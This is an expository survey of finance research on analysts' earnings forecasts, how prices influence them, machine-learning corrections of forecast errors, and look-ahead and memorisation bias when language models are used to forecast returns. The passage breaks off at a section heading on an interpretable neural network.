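LLaMA3's training text runs to March 2023, so it may cover what happened to many of these companies after the reports came out. When the model turns a 2010 report on a successful company into numbers, those numbers could reflect the later success. Training the ridge regression only on past returns does not remove this look-ahead bias. Lv therefore repeated the test with four language models, using only the months after each model's training text ended.

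| Language model | Test period | Months | Long-short return per month | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | January 2019 – June 2024 | 66 | 1.76% | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa | March 2019 – June 2024 | 64 | 2.01% | 2.4 |
| LLaMA2 | October 2022 – June 2024 | 21 | 1.59% | 1.0 |
| LLaMA3 | April 2023 – June 2024 | 15 | 2.70% | 1.4 |

The t-statistics come from the reported means and standard deviations and assume that monthly returns are independent. All four portfolios made money, but the two LLaMA tests are too short to rule out luck. BERT and RoBERTa provide better evidence, although their test periods are nearly the same and the returns are not adjusted for risk. Their results make it unlikely that knowledge of the outcomes explains the whole result, but they can't show how much that knowledge added to LLaMA3's returns before 2023.

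## Whether prices shape forecasts and whether investors share them

Analysts tend to forecast more growth when stock prices are high. If investors share these forecasts, changes in the forecasts could explain most of the stock market's rises and falls. But analysts see stock prices, so they may raise their forecasts because prices have risen.

### How much of the market's movement forecasts account for

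Delao and Myers (2021), in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, divide the variation in the price-dividend ratio of the S&P 500 between expected dividend growth and expected returns. With $pd_t$ for the logarithm of the ratio, and $\Delta d$ and $r$ for dividend growth and returns, also in logarithms, the ratio is approximately

$$pd_t = \text{constant} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\rho^{j-1}E^*_t[\Delta d_{t+j}]}_{G_t} - \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\rho^{j-1}E^*_t[r_{t+j}]}_{H_t},$$

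where $E^*$ is what investors expect and $\rho$ is slightly below 1. Investors who pay a high price relative to dividends must expect fast dividend growth or low returns, unless they think the ratio will keep rising without limit. It follows that

$$1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G_t, pd_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(pd_t)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(-H_t, pd_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(pd_t)},$$

so the two terms are the shares of the variation that come from expected growth and expected returns.

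De La O and Myers take growth expectations from analysts' forecasts for the companies in the index, and return expectations from a survey of chief financial officers. Dividend growth forecasts account for at least 93% of the variation in the price-dividend ratio between 2003 and 2015, and earnings growth forecasts account for at least 63% of the variation in the price-earnings ratio between 1976 and 2015. Forecasts for the next two years alone account for about 65% of the variation in either ratio.

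The finance chiefs' expected returns changed little over time and, if anything, rose slightly when prices were high. But actual returns were typically low after prices had been high relative to dividends. Taken at face value, the surveys suggest that people paid high prices because they expected growth that often did not occur.

But these shares of the variation are based on covariances, which do not establish causation. Suppose an analyst assumes that investors always require the same return, and forecasts whatever growth would justify today's price. These forecasts would account for all of the variation in the ratio, no matter what had moved prices.

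### Three explanations for the correlation

Forecasts and prices could move together because investors hold the analysts' beliefs, because analysts infer growth from prices, or because both groups respond to the same news. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Forecasts after a price rise unrelated to earnings | What follows unusually high forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Investors hold the analysts' beliefs | No change | Disappointing earnings and low returns, if the beliefs are too optimistic |
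| Analysts infer growth from prices | Forecasts rise | Disappointing earnings and low returns, if something other than growth had raised prices |
| Both respond correctly to the same news | No change | No predictable disappointment |

Disappointing earnings and low returns therefore cannot show whether investors share the analysts' optimism. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of \$4 next year, and everyone correctly expects dividends to grow by 4% a year forever. Investors require a return of 8%, so the share costs $4/(0.08 - 0.04) = 100$ dollars. Investors then become more willing to take risks and require only 7.5%, which raises the price to \$114.29. An analyst who still assumes a required return of 8% concludes that growth must be $0.08 - 4/114.29 = 0.045$, or 4.5%.

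Dividends then grow by 4%, and shareholders earn 7.5% a year. The analyst's forecast rose with the price, turned out too high and was followed by lower returns, as happens with long-term growth forecasts (LTG) in real data. Yet investors correctly expected growth of 4% throughout.

*The impact of prices on analyst cash flow expectations* (Chaudhry, 2025) argues that the evidence on analysts' forecasts can fit either a market of rational investors or one in which rising prices mislead everyone. In one model the paper considers, people who see prices rise expect them to rise further, and then raise their growth forecasts to justify that expectation. Prices shape analysts' forecasts in this model, but investors share those forecasts.

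### Price changes that have nothing to do with earnings

To find out whether prices affect forecasts, Chaudhry starts from two equations:

$$\Delta p = Mz + \varepsilon, \qquad \Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta p + \nu .$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the change in a share's price between two of an analyst's forecasts, $\Delta y$ is the change in the forecast, and $\alpha$ is the effect of the price on the forecast. A simple regression of $\Delta y$ on $\Delta p$ can't isolate $\alpha$, because news about earnings affects both $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$. The solution is to find some buying or selling, $z$, that has nothing to do with the company's prospects. If $z$ affects forecasts only through the price, then

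$$\alpha = \frac{\text{effect of } z \text{ on forecasts}}{\text{effect of } z \text{ on the price}} .$$

In an earlier draft of the article, Chaudhry (2024) uses two sources of such trading. One is the yearly update of the Russell indexes. The Russell 1000 contains roughly the 1,000 largest US companies and the Russell 2000 the next 2,000. The index provider ranks companies by market value in May and changes the indexes in June. Historically, more institutional money has followed the Russell 2000, so when a company slips just below the Russell 1000 cutoff, funds buy its shares and the price tends to rise.

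Chaudhry compares companies within 150 places of a cutoff, holding constant their market value on the ranking day, and uses the change in the share of each company's market value that index-following investors need to hold. In data for 1999 to 2018, an increase of one percentage point in this share raised the price by 0.573% and analysts' earnings forecasts for the next one to four years by 0.238%. Dividing the second number by the first gives $\alpha = 0.42$, so a 1% price rise increases forecasts by about 0.42%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06% to 0.77%.

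The other source is money that savers move into and out of mutual funds. A fund that receives new money tends to buy more of the shares it already owns. If a fund owns 2% of a company and inflows increase its assets by 10%, its predicted purchase is another 0.2% of the company. Chaudhry adds up these predicted purchases across funds, using their holdings from two quarters earlier. Between 1982 and 2020, predicted purchases of 0.2% of a company's shares raised the price by about 0.7% and earnings forecasts by about 0.14%. This implies that a 1% price rise increases forecasts by 0.21%, with a confidence interval from 0.08% to 0.33%.

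A 1% price rise also increased LTG by about 0.05 percentage points. This increase justifies only part of the price rise, because LTG covers only three to five years. An extra 0.05 points of growth for five years raises earnings by about 0.25%, which is close to the change in the yearly forecasts. In the $100 example, 0.04 points of extra growth would justify the whole price rise, but only if it lasted forever.

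Analysts did not reverse these increases within a year. There is some evidence that they did so after three to four years, when the effect on prices was also fading, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

### How much of the correlation comes from prices

Chaudhry compares $\alpha$ with the slope from the simple regression, which also picks up shared news and beliefs. With the fund-flow estimates, $\alpha$ is 74% of the slope for yearly earnings forecasts and 125% for LTG. A share above 100% is hard to interpret. Chaudhry attributes this to analysts reacting to only some of the price changes in a quarter, such as those in the last month, which makes the simple slope too small.

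Once Chaudhry corrects for this, the effect of prices on forecasts accounts for 40% of the covariance between prices and yearly earnings forecasts, and 61% of the covariance between prices and LTG. The correction roughly halves both shares and has to be estimated by comparing results across five kinds of forecast, so the exact shares are less certain than the finding that prices affect forecasts. The rest of the covariance comes from news and beliefs that reach both analysts and investors, and the design cannot separate correct responses to news from shared optimism.

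The main threat to the fund-flow estimates is that funds' holdings may be related to news about the companies they own. Suppose the government cuts taxes for small companies, so analysts raise their forecasts for these companies and savers put money into funds that own them. Forecasts and predicted purchases would then rise together even if analysts never looked at prices. Growth funds carry 83% of the weight in the LTG estimate, so news about growth companies could cause the same problem.

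Chaudhry therefore controls for company size, valuation, profitability, investment and exposure to the market, and lets the effect of each vary from quarter to quarter. The results remain similar, and they also hold when using only index funds or only funds that own many companies. These checks address the most obvious kinds of shared news but can't rule out every other kind.

The Russell estimates would be misleading if joining the index improved a company's earnings, for example because its new shareholders supervised managers better. Chaudhry argues that better earnings cannot be the whole explanation, because analysts' forecast errors became more negative after the price rise. But raising a forecast makes its error more negative by the amount of the increase, whatever the company earns. Earlier studies that Chaudhry cites provide better evidence, because they found that companies that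 moved into the Russell 2000 did not become more profitable.

Bordalo and colleagues object in *Finance without exotic risk* that analysts can raise a forecast without good news or a price rise, because they may be correcting an earlier overreaction to bad news. This is possible, but it does not easily explain the Russell results. Companies just above and just below the cutoff have similar market values, and Chaudhry also controls for which index they were in before. The objection would explain the results only if analysts had overreacted more to bad news about the companies that later attracted index funds.

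Jin and Li (2023) reach a similar conclusion in a very preliminary draft, *Over-Attributing Price Movements to Cash Flows*. They find that analysts revise their forecasts for earnings more than two years ahead to fit price movements, even those caused by something unrelated to the company's prospects. The revisions often come after the price has moved, which suggests that the forecasts did not cause the movement. Analysts overreact at first and later reverse part of the revision.

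Jin and Li estimate that the effect of prices on forecasts accounts for about a third of the correlation between returns and forecast changes for individual stocks, and about half for the whole market. Chaudhry's method cannot produce a figure for the whole market because it compares companies within the same period. If half of the market-level correlation comes from prices influencing forecasts, then the fractions that Delao and Myers calculate greatly overstate how much analysts' beliefs move the market.

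Company managers who value takeover targets interpret prices differently from analysts. *Learning about Discount Rates*, by Dessaint, Gondhi and Peress, finds that when unrelated trading moves a target's share price, managers change the return they require rather than their forecast of the target's growth.

### The reply of Bordalo and colleagues

Bordalo and colleagues accept that analysts may take some information from prices, but reply that this can't explain the evidence if investors are rational, because prices would then predict returns more strongly than they do.

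The argument starts with rational investors whose required returns change over time. Let $G$ be the growth that they correctly expect and $pd$ the logarithm of the price-dividend ratio. Leaving out constants, the expected return is

$$E[r] = k\,(G - pd), \qquad k > 0 .$$

If prices are high for a given amount of expected growth, investors must be willing to accept a low return. Now suppose analysts give the price a weight of $\varphi$ and their own correct estimate a weight of $1-\varphi$, so that their forecast is $F = (1-\varphi)G + \varphi\,pd$. Solving this for $G$ and substituting gives

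$$E[r] = \frac{k}{1-\varphi}\,(F - pd) .$$

High forecasts should therefore predict high returns, and high prices should predict low ones. Both effects are twice as strong when analysts give the price a weight of one half as when they ignore it. Bordalo and colleagues also allow analysts to be more or less sensitive to news than investors, which changes the size of the effects but not their signs.

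The results for value and growth shares do not fit these predictions. LTG again predicts lower returns, and the price-dividend ratio mostly has no statistically significant effect.

The regression provides only weak evidence about the effect of prices. At a one-year horizon, a one-standard-deviation increase in the price-dividend ratio predicts a return 2.6 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 37 points lower to 32 points higher, so the true effect could be very large. The forecasts and the ratio are also correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

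The negative effect of LTG is a better argument, because no value of $\varphi$ below 1 can produce it in this model. But the model assumes that analysts use today's price. If they react late, as Jin and Li find, their forecasts partly reflect old prices, and the model no longer guarantees a positive sign. Stefan Nagel has also suggested that short-lived changes in profits may affect the price-dividend ratio, making it a poor measure of the returns investors require. Bordalo and colleagues think it implausible that forecasts based on prices would measure required returns better than the prices themselves. They get similar results when they use past returns or the book-to-market ratio instead.

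Their other main test, which attributed almost none of the return gap between value and growth shares to risk, is more vulnerable to analysts' use of prices. If analysts give prices a weight of $\varphi$, the test detects only a fraction $1-\varphi$ of the true risk premium. The one-year estimate was −0.6%, with an upper confidence limit of about 2.2%. With $\varphi = 0.5$, the true premium could be as high as 4.4%, enough to explain the whole return gap of 4.1%.

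Bordalo and colleagues show that analysts don't simply copy prices. Earnings news explains changes in forecasts that returns don't explain. At a one-year horizon, the correlation between actual returns and the returns implied by analysts' forecasts is 36% for growth shares and 52% for value shares. But correlations this low also mean that investors' beliefs could differ considerably from analysts'.

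The reply therefore rebuts the claim that analysts only infer growth from prices. It also makes it harder to explain the returns on value and growth shares with rational investors alone. It does not contradict Chaudhry's finding that prices affect forecasts, and it does not show how much of a rise in forecasts reflects beliefs investors already held.

### Whose beliefs the surveys measure

To find out whether investors share analysts' forecasts, researchers would ideally ask both groups about the same companies' earnings. But most surveys of investors ask about returns on the whole market, so they allow only an indirect comparison.

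An average of all investors' answers can also be a poor measure of the beliefs that set prices. Adam and Nagel point out that only investors who are free to buy or sell a little more set the price at any moment. An optimist who cannot borrow more money, or a pessimist who cannot sell short, may hold strong views that have no further effect on the price.

In *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, Thesmar and Verner (2026) use forecasts from Value Line, an independent research firm, to construct expected market returns for 1956 to 2024 and compare them with other surveys. The table shows how each group's expected return relates to the market's earnings-price ratio, which is high when shares are cheap relative to earnings.

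| Whose expected return | Years of data | When shares are cheap, the group expects | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Line, next four years | 69 | Higher returns | 59% |
| Analysts in I/B/E/S, next year | 22 | Lower returns | 18% |
| Chief financial officers, next ten years | 23 | Lower returns | 20% |
| Chief financial officers, next year | 23 | No clear difference | 3% |
| Individual investors, next year | 27 | No clear difference | 4% |
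| Institutional investors, next year | 36 | No clear difference | 1% |
| Professional forecasters, next year | 73 | No clear difference | Under 1% |

The result for I/B/E/S analysts depends on the measure. When Thesmar and Verner subtract the bond yield from expected returns and use the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE) instead, the link is no longer statistically significant. The link for Value Line remains strong. It also holds when the sample covers only 1988 to 2020, so Value Line's longer history does not explain the difference.

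Other surveys show that professional investors are divided, as analysts are. According to Thesmar and Verner's review, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) found that individual and institutional investors expected higher returns when prices were high and after prices had risen. *Stock Price Booms and Expected Capital Gains* explains this pattern with a model in which optimism raises prices and rising prices increase optimism, until the boom ends. By contrast, Dahlquist and Ibert (2024) found that asset managers expected lower returns when prices were high.

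### When naive and sophisticated investors disagree

Thesmar and Verner explain the disagreement with a model with two groups of investors. Naive investors expect high returns after prices have risen, while sophisticated ones form correct expectations and trade against them. For the market to clear, the weighted average of the two groups' expected returns must equal the return investors require to hold all the shares.

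Suppose this reward is 6% a year and naive investors have a quarter of the weight. At first, both groups expect 6%. After a boom, naive investors expect 12%. Sophisticated investors must then expect 4%, because $0.25 \times 12 + 0.75 \times 4 = 6$. Prices have risen and the true expected return has fallen, but a correctly weighted survey of all investors would still average 6%. The average can therefore stay the same even when each group's beliefs change a lot.

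The model also predicts more trading when the two groups' expectations move apart. Trading volume does rise when individual investors' expectations and Value Line's change by different amounts, but these differences explain at most 6% of the variation in volume.

Value Line's forecasts suggest a very different explanation of market movements from De la O and Myers's. In one version of Thesmar and Verner's calculation, expected returns account for 60% of the variation in the price-earnings ratio and expected earnings growth for only 11%, which is not statistically significant. The price-earnings ratio that Value Line expects four years later accounts for the remaining 29%.

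The two calculations cover different years, and *Time-Varying Drivers of Stock Prices* (Mai, 2024) finds that the roles of different expectations change over time. The source of the expectations probably matters more than the years covered. Delao and Myers combine analysts' growth forecasts with CFOs' expected returns, while the other calculation takes both from Value Line. *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices* (Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, 2026) shows that estimates of how far prices differ from fundamental value depend almost entirely on forecasts of long-run returns. Researchers who use different forecasts of those returns can therefore disagree even if they use the same prices.

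Value Line's forecasts leave open whose return expectations are right. Its expected returns predict actual ones, explaining 17% of the variation in four-year returns on the companies it covers. For returns above the bond yield, they explain only 6%, which is not statistically significant. When CAPE was low, Value Line also raised its expected returns about twice as much as later returns justified, though only before 1988. And Value Line is a research firm, so treating its forecasts as the beliefs of sophisticated investors is an assumption, as it is with brokerage analysts.

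Different groups may still make some of the same kinds of mistake. *Are Equity Investors Rational* (Jayakumar, 2025) reports that Bianchi, Lee, Ludvigson and Ma find predictable errors in the beliefs of investors, professional forecasters and analysts. This does not show that investors share analysts' forecasts for particular companies, since both groups can be too optimistic about different shares.

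Even when investors share analysts' beliefs, those beliefs may have only a small immediate effect on prices. In a separate paper, *How Much Do Subjective Growth Expectations Matter for Asset Prices?*, Chaudhry estimates how investors' growth expectations change around analysts' announcements and finds that only 10% to 30% of a change enters the price at once. If a change in beliefs would justify a 10% price rise, the share might rise by only 1% to 3% at first. A researcher who looked only at that response would conclude that investors had largely ignored the analysts.

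## Predicting and removing forecast errors with machine learning

Nobody knows how wrong a consensus forecast is until the company reports its earnings. A more accurate forecast made at the same time would give an early estimate. With $F$ for the consensus, $M$ for a computer's forecast and $A$ for actual earnings, the analysts' forecast error is

$$A - F = (A - M) + (M - F).$$

If $M$ is the best forecast that the available information allows, nobody can predict $A - M$, so $M - F$ is the best estimate of the analysts' error. Its negative, $F - M$, is called conditional bias and is positive when analysts are too optimistic. If investors share the analysts' mistakes, stocks with a high conditional bias should be overpriced, and an investor can short them and buy stocks with a low conditional bias.

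The trade fails if investors have already corrected the analysts' forecasts. A test on past data is invalid if $M$ contains information that only came out later, as seems to have happened in the best-known study of this kind.

### Why past errors can mislead

A straightforward way to correct today's forecasts is to predict their errors by regressing past errors on company traits, such as growth or size. But a trait can be correlated with a characteristic of the analyst that the regression omits.

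Suppose two fast-growing companies will each earn $2.00 a share. One analyst, whose bank wants underwriting work, forecasts $2.20 for the first company. Another analyst, who has no such motive, forecasts $2.00 for the second. If both kinds of analyst were equally common in the past, the regression estimates that forecasts for fast-growing companies are 10 cents too high on average. Subtracting 10 cents from each forecast gives $2.10 and $1.90, so both are now off by 10 cents.

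In 2013 the accounting researcher Eric So instead used linear regressions to forecast earnings themselves from company traits and compared the results with analysts' current forecasts. In the example, this method would forecast $2.00 for both companies and find a bias of 20 cents in the first forecast and none in the second. He used the gap to study whether share prices reflect the predictable part of analysts' errors.

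The method can misclassify private information as optimism, for example when the first analyst forecasts $2.20 because a supplier has mentioned large orders. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, find that analysts' forecasts are more accurate than So's linear ones, and that most of the return prediction disappears after the 2000s. They also point out that researchers often choose predictors that later work has shown to be effective, so the forecasts are not fully out of sample.

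### A random forest as the benchmark

Van Binsbergen and colleagues replace the linear regression with a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees. They make monthly forecasts for US companies from 1986 to 2019, using each company's latest earnings, share price, returns and 67 financial ratios. They also use the unemployment rate and the growth of consumption, GDP and industrial production. The analysts' forecast is another input, so the algorithm can use their private information while correcting their bias.

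A decision tree divides companies into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. In one illustration, the first question is whether a company's past earnings, on a standardised scale, are below 0.051. The average outcome is 0.06 for companies below the threshold and 0.73 for the rest. The tree then divides each group again, perhaps by share price. At each step, the algorithm picks the variable and threshold that reduce the squared error most. A company's forecast is the average past outcome in its final group $R$:

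$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N_R}\sum_{i \in R} y_i ,$$

where $N_R$ is the number of past observations in the group.

A single tree can fit chance patterns in its training data, so the forest averages the forecasts of 2,000 trees. Each tree is up to seven splits deep and fitted to a random 1% of the training data, which come from the most recent year, or the most recent two years for two-year forecasts. Van Binsbergen and colleagues then subtract the forest's forecast from the analysts' forecast and divide the difference by the share price to get the conditional bias.

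| Horizon | Actual earnings per share | Analysts' average overestimate | Forest's average overestimate | Analysts' squared error | Forest's squared error | Conditional bias, % of share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $0.291 | $0.028 | $0.000 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Two quarters | $0.323 | $0.053 | −$0.001 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.7% |
| Three quarters | $0.341 | $0.072 | $0.002 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.7% |
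| One year | $1.167 | $0.154 | $0.027 | 0.686 | 0.670 | 2.1% |
| Two years | $1.387 | $0.384 | −$0.004 | 2.009 | 1.897 | 3.5% |

Analysts' forecasts were about 10% too high one quarter ahead and 28% too high two years ahead. The random forest removed nearly all of this average optimism, but subtracting a constant from every forecast could have done the same. Squared errors are a harder test, and the forest's were only 2% lower than analysts' one year ahead and 6% lower two years ahead.

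Van Binsbergen and colleagues tested whether the bias predicts returns by averaging it across horizons and sorting stocks into five groups each month. They also measured how much companies in each group increased their number of shares over the year.

| Conditional bias | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return per month | 1.32% | 0.98% | 0.79% | 0.47% | −0.14% |
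| Yearly growth in number of shares | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 6.5% |

Buying the first group and shorting the last earned 1.46% a month, with an alpha of 1.54% in a five-factor model. Van Binsbergen and colleagues see the second row as evidence that managers recognise excessive optimism about their companies and sell new shares while the price is high.

They also combined 27 known patterns in returns into one score for each share. Buying shares with good scores and shorting those with bad scores earned 2.13% a month among companies with the highest bias, compared with 0.60% among those with the lowest. If these results were sound, analysts' mistakes would help explain many differences in returns that other researchers attribute to risk.

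### The alpha that disappeared

In *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, published later in the same journal, Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) note that an alpha of 1.54% a month is far larger than studies using classical statistical methods had found. They attribute the difference to look-ahead bias. Once they remove the bias, the alpha disappears, and linear models forecast earnings as accurately as the random forest and give higher trading profits. Other machine-learning models, alone or combined, do not restore the predictability. Van Binsbergen and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

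An earnings model can easily use future information by mistake if its data are dated by fiscal period instead of by announcement. Companies report two to three months after a fiscal period ends, according to slides that van Binsbergen and colleagues (2020) presented on an early version of their work. Suppose a company's year ends on 31 December, analysts expect earnings of $2.20 a share, and the company reports $2.00 on 1 March. If a database files the result under December, a program that simulates a forecast for 31 January may treat the $2.00 as known. It would then forecast that the analysts are too optimistic and short the share a month before the bad news. This is a general danger, and the mistake that Zhang and colleagues found may have been a different one.

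In the original paper, Van Binsbergen and colleagues replaced the forest's forecasts with the earnings that companies later reported, and the trading returns became many times larger. They used this result to put their own large returns in context, but it also suggests that even a small leak of information about future earnings could produce an alpha of 1.54% a month.

The analysts' average overestimates in the first table do not depend on the random forest, because they compare forecasts directly with actual earnings. The forest's accuracy, the conditional bias and the portfolio returns do depend on it. The finding on share issuance has some separate support, because van Binsbergen and colleagues also found it with a linear forecast they built to avoid choosing predictors with hindsight.

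A result can hold up after look-ahead bias is removed. In *Corrigendum*, Bianchi, Büchner and colleagues (2021) corrected their study of bond returns, which had used information that was not available at the time. Their neural networks then predicted returns less well, but the predictability was still statistically and economically significant.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of predictors, as van Binsbergen and colleagues said of linear models. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, measure how much this can matter when researchers predict returns directly. An investor in 1990 could not have known which company traits later researchers would find to predict returns, so they gave their algorithm more than 18,000 signals built mechanically from financial statements. From 1987 to 2019, an equally weighted long-short portfolio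 based on its predictions earned 0.95% a month. Portfolios based on the same type of algorithm and two lists of predictors from published research earned 3.57% and 5.18% a month.

### When machines beat analysts

Even without any leak, most machine forecasts may be worse than the analysts'. *Expectations Matter*, by John Campbell, Harrison Ham and two colleagues, finds that 80% of the machine forecasts it evaluates fail to beat analysts' forecasts.

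An earlier version of the study is a chapter of a dissertation by Ham (2024), *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning*, which describes the comparison in detail. It covers 3,024 models, built from six algorithms and many combinations of design choices. Each model trains only on earnings that companies have already reported by the forecast date. The measure of success is

$$\text{machine's advantage} = \frac{|A - F| - |A - M|}{P},$$

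where $P$ is the share price. A negative number means that the analysts were more accurate.

The most important choice was how heavily to penalise large errors when training a model. If nine forecasts miss by 10 cents and one misses by $3, the large miss accounts for 99% of the total squared error but 77% of the total absolute error. A model that minimises squared errors will therefore adapt to a few extreme companies. Minimising absolute errors instead raised the average advantage by 6.3% of the share price, about a typical company's yearly earnings. Success was also measured by absolute errors, but Ham reports that the same choices perform best when it is measured by squared errors.

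Models also did better when Ham chose their settings by testing them on data from after the training period, instead of mixing the dates. Predicting analysts' errors worked better than predicting earnings directly. This is consistent with the example of the two fast-growing companies because these models can also use the analysts' current forecasts, so they can treat a forecast of $2.20 differently from one of $2.00 even if the companies are otherwise alike.

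According to *Expectations Matter*, the most accurate model corrects biases that mostly relate to analysts' previous errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the share price. Only some of these relationships are linear. The next table uses Ham's results to show how much the best model reduced the average error for a $10 share.

| | Next quarter, as a yearly rate | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
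| All companies | 1.9 cents | 6.0 cents |
| Largest fifth of companies | 0.6 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Smallest fifth of companies | 5.7 cents | 17.1 cents |

The best model hardly improves on the consensus for the largest fifth of companies, which account for 87% of total market value. It helps much more with small companies and distant years.

Ham's results also cast doubt on the original random forest. When Ham's random forest forecast earnings directly with analysts' forecasts as an input, as van Binsbergen and colleagues' did, it did not beat analysts either one quarter or two years ahead. However, the two studies use different samples and measure accuracy differently.

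### Whether investors make the same mistakes

*Expectations Matter* also tests whether investors' expectations are closer to analysts' forecasts or to those of machine-learning models. Suppose analysts expect earnings of $2.20 per share, the best model forecasts $2.10, and the company reports $2.10. If the share price hardly moves, investors had probably expected about $2.10. Ham regresses the return in the three days around each announcement on the earnings surprise, measured against one forecast at a time. The closer a forecast is to what investors expected, the more strongly returns should respond to the surprise measured against it.

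Returns responded more strongly to surprises measured against more accurate forecasts. For 83% of the models, the response was weaker than for surprises measured against the analysts' forecasts, but for the best models it was stronger. The published study concludes that investors correct most of the analysts' predictable bias, although prices can take up to nine months to reflect the rest.

When analysts are predictably too optimistic, investors correct for most of the bias, so the consensus overstates what investors expect. This correction helps explain why trading against the bias may earn little, although investors' delay in making it leaves some room for profit.

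Other machine learning work does report returns. *Predicting Future Earnings Changes Using Machine Learning and Detailed Financial Data* (Chen, Cho and colleagues) predicts only whether a company's earnings will rise or fall over the next year. Given one company whose earnings will rise and one whose will fall, its models rank the two correctly about 68% of the time. Long-short portfolios based on the predictions earned 5.0% to 9.7% a year after adjusting for company size. Adjusting for size alone leaves out other common sources of return, so part of this could still be a reward for risk.

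### Analysts and machines together

The best machine forecasts depend on analysts' work. Without analysts' forecasts among the inputs, none of Ham's six algorithms beat the analysts for the next quarter, and only one clearly beat them two years ahead. When the algorithms were given analysts' forecasts and trained to predict analysts' errors, all six beat the analysts.

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2022), by Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues, likewise concludes that people and AI complement each other in making accurate forecasts. It also finds that analysts catch up with machines over time, especially once alternative data (unconventional sources such as satellite images and card payments) cover a company and the analysts' employers have built up AI capabilities. Ham also finds that the gap shrinks. Over the last ten years of the data, to 2020, the best model's advantage on a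 $10 share was about 1 cent for the next quarter and 3 cents two years ahead. Analysts may have adopted machine learning themselves, but Ham has only circumstantial evidence of this.

Outside the United States, analysts still seem to forecast more accurately than machines at short horizons. Ye (2025), in *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?*, compares the two groups' forecasts up to one year ahead in 47 stock markets between 1985 and 2024. Machines improved faster than analysts but did not overtake them. The analysts' lead was larger in countries with more data and greater transparency. Ye suggests that analysts can use context to judge, for example, whether a setback is temporary.

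A European reform known as MiFID II offers some evidence on why analysts have the lead. From 2018 it required asset managers to pay for research separately from trading. Analysts' pay and coverage then fell, and so did their advantage over the machine-learning models, which suggests that it depended on expensive research. However, Ye uses one standard model design in every country and does not look for the best one. Ham finds that design choices matter a great deal, so a better-designed model might have outperformed the analysts.

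Machines have a much larger advantage in forecasting aggregate corporate earnings growth. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026) summarises a working paper by Bianchi, Lee, Ludvigson and Ma, whose machine forecasts for 2005 to 2023 are 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. Analysts kept forecasting growth of roughly 10% to 20% even when earnings collapsed in 2008, whereas the algorithm responded to warning signs in credit and Treasury markets. It departs from the survey forecast only if doing so would have improved accuracy in tests on the preceding data.

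One reason for the larger advantage may be that errors about individual companies partly cancel out in the total, while failing to foresee a recession causes errors for nearly every company at once. But the test period contains only two recessions, and in Ham's company-level data the machine forecasts lost some of their advantage around the end of recessions.

### Language models and remembered outcomes

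Researchers can end a random forest's training data at any date they choose, but a ready-made language model may already have been trained on text that reports the outcomes they want it to predict. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) call this the memorisation problem.

A model that has memorized even a small share of past outcomes can appear much better at forecasting than it is. If it recalls the direction of one in ten share price movements and guesses the others at random, it will be right $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55\%$ of the time. That would be an impressive record for a stock picker, but the model's accuracy would fall to 50% on new price movements.

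Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, show that the problem can arise even if nobody asks the model for a forecast. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read transcripts of earnings calls by S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2024 and rate each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. They then used these ratings to predict monthly returns. They did this twice with the same transcripts, and the second time they added one sentence telling the model that the ratings would help predict returns.

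The extra sentence made the ratings better at predicting returns in months before October 2023, when the model's knowledge ends, but not in later months. The sentence contained no news about any company, so the improvement probably came from associations between companies and returns in the training text. Cao and colleagues therefore advise against telling a model what its ratings are for. The test covered only 15 months after the cutoff, so it could have missed a small lasting benefit.

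*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), by Gao, Jiang and Yan, proposes a way to measure memorization directly. For each news headline about a company, the researchers ask Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how the share price moved on the next trading day, without showing it the headline. They then add the probabilities that the model assigns to "up" and "down". A high total suggests that the model may have memorized the outcome, since the prompt contains no news. If a model's forecasts are accurate mainly where this total is high, memorization is a likely explanation. The researchers apply the method to more than 91,000 headlines from 2012 to 2023, and to forecasts of companies' capital expenditure based on earnings calls.

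The simplest protection against look-ahead is to test a model only on events after its training text ends, as Lv did with analysts' reports. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a November 2026 benchmark designed to exclude look-ahead, reports that language-model traders earned only a return for exposure to the market. Tests of this kind have to be short, and the test period starts over with each new model. An investor might therefore have to choose between a newer model and an older one with a longer test record.

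Researchers also use language models to simulate investors. In a 2024 study described by Ye, Fedyk and colleagues asked GPT-4 and people the same investment questions. The model's answers had a correlation of about 70% with people's rankings of investments, but they resembled the views of young, high-income men too closely. Memorised outcomes are a problem here too, even though a simulated investor does not need to be right. A model playing an investor in January 2008 should reproduce the hopes people had then, but its training text also describes the crash that followed.

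## A neural network that predicts returns only through analyst consensus

In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, Changeun Kim, Younwoo Jeong and Bong-Gyu Jang use a neural network, the CB-APM, to estimate what analysts think and predict returns from those estimates alone. Most other machine-learning research on analysts tries to correct their forecasts or beat them. Kim, Jeong and Jang treat analysts' beliefs as "a sufficient statistic for the market's high-dimensional information set". Their model predicts annual returns better when they tie it to analyst data, but the appendices of the April 2026 draft suggest that much of its predictive power comes from information that the analyst data do not contain.

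### From company traits to returns

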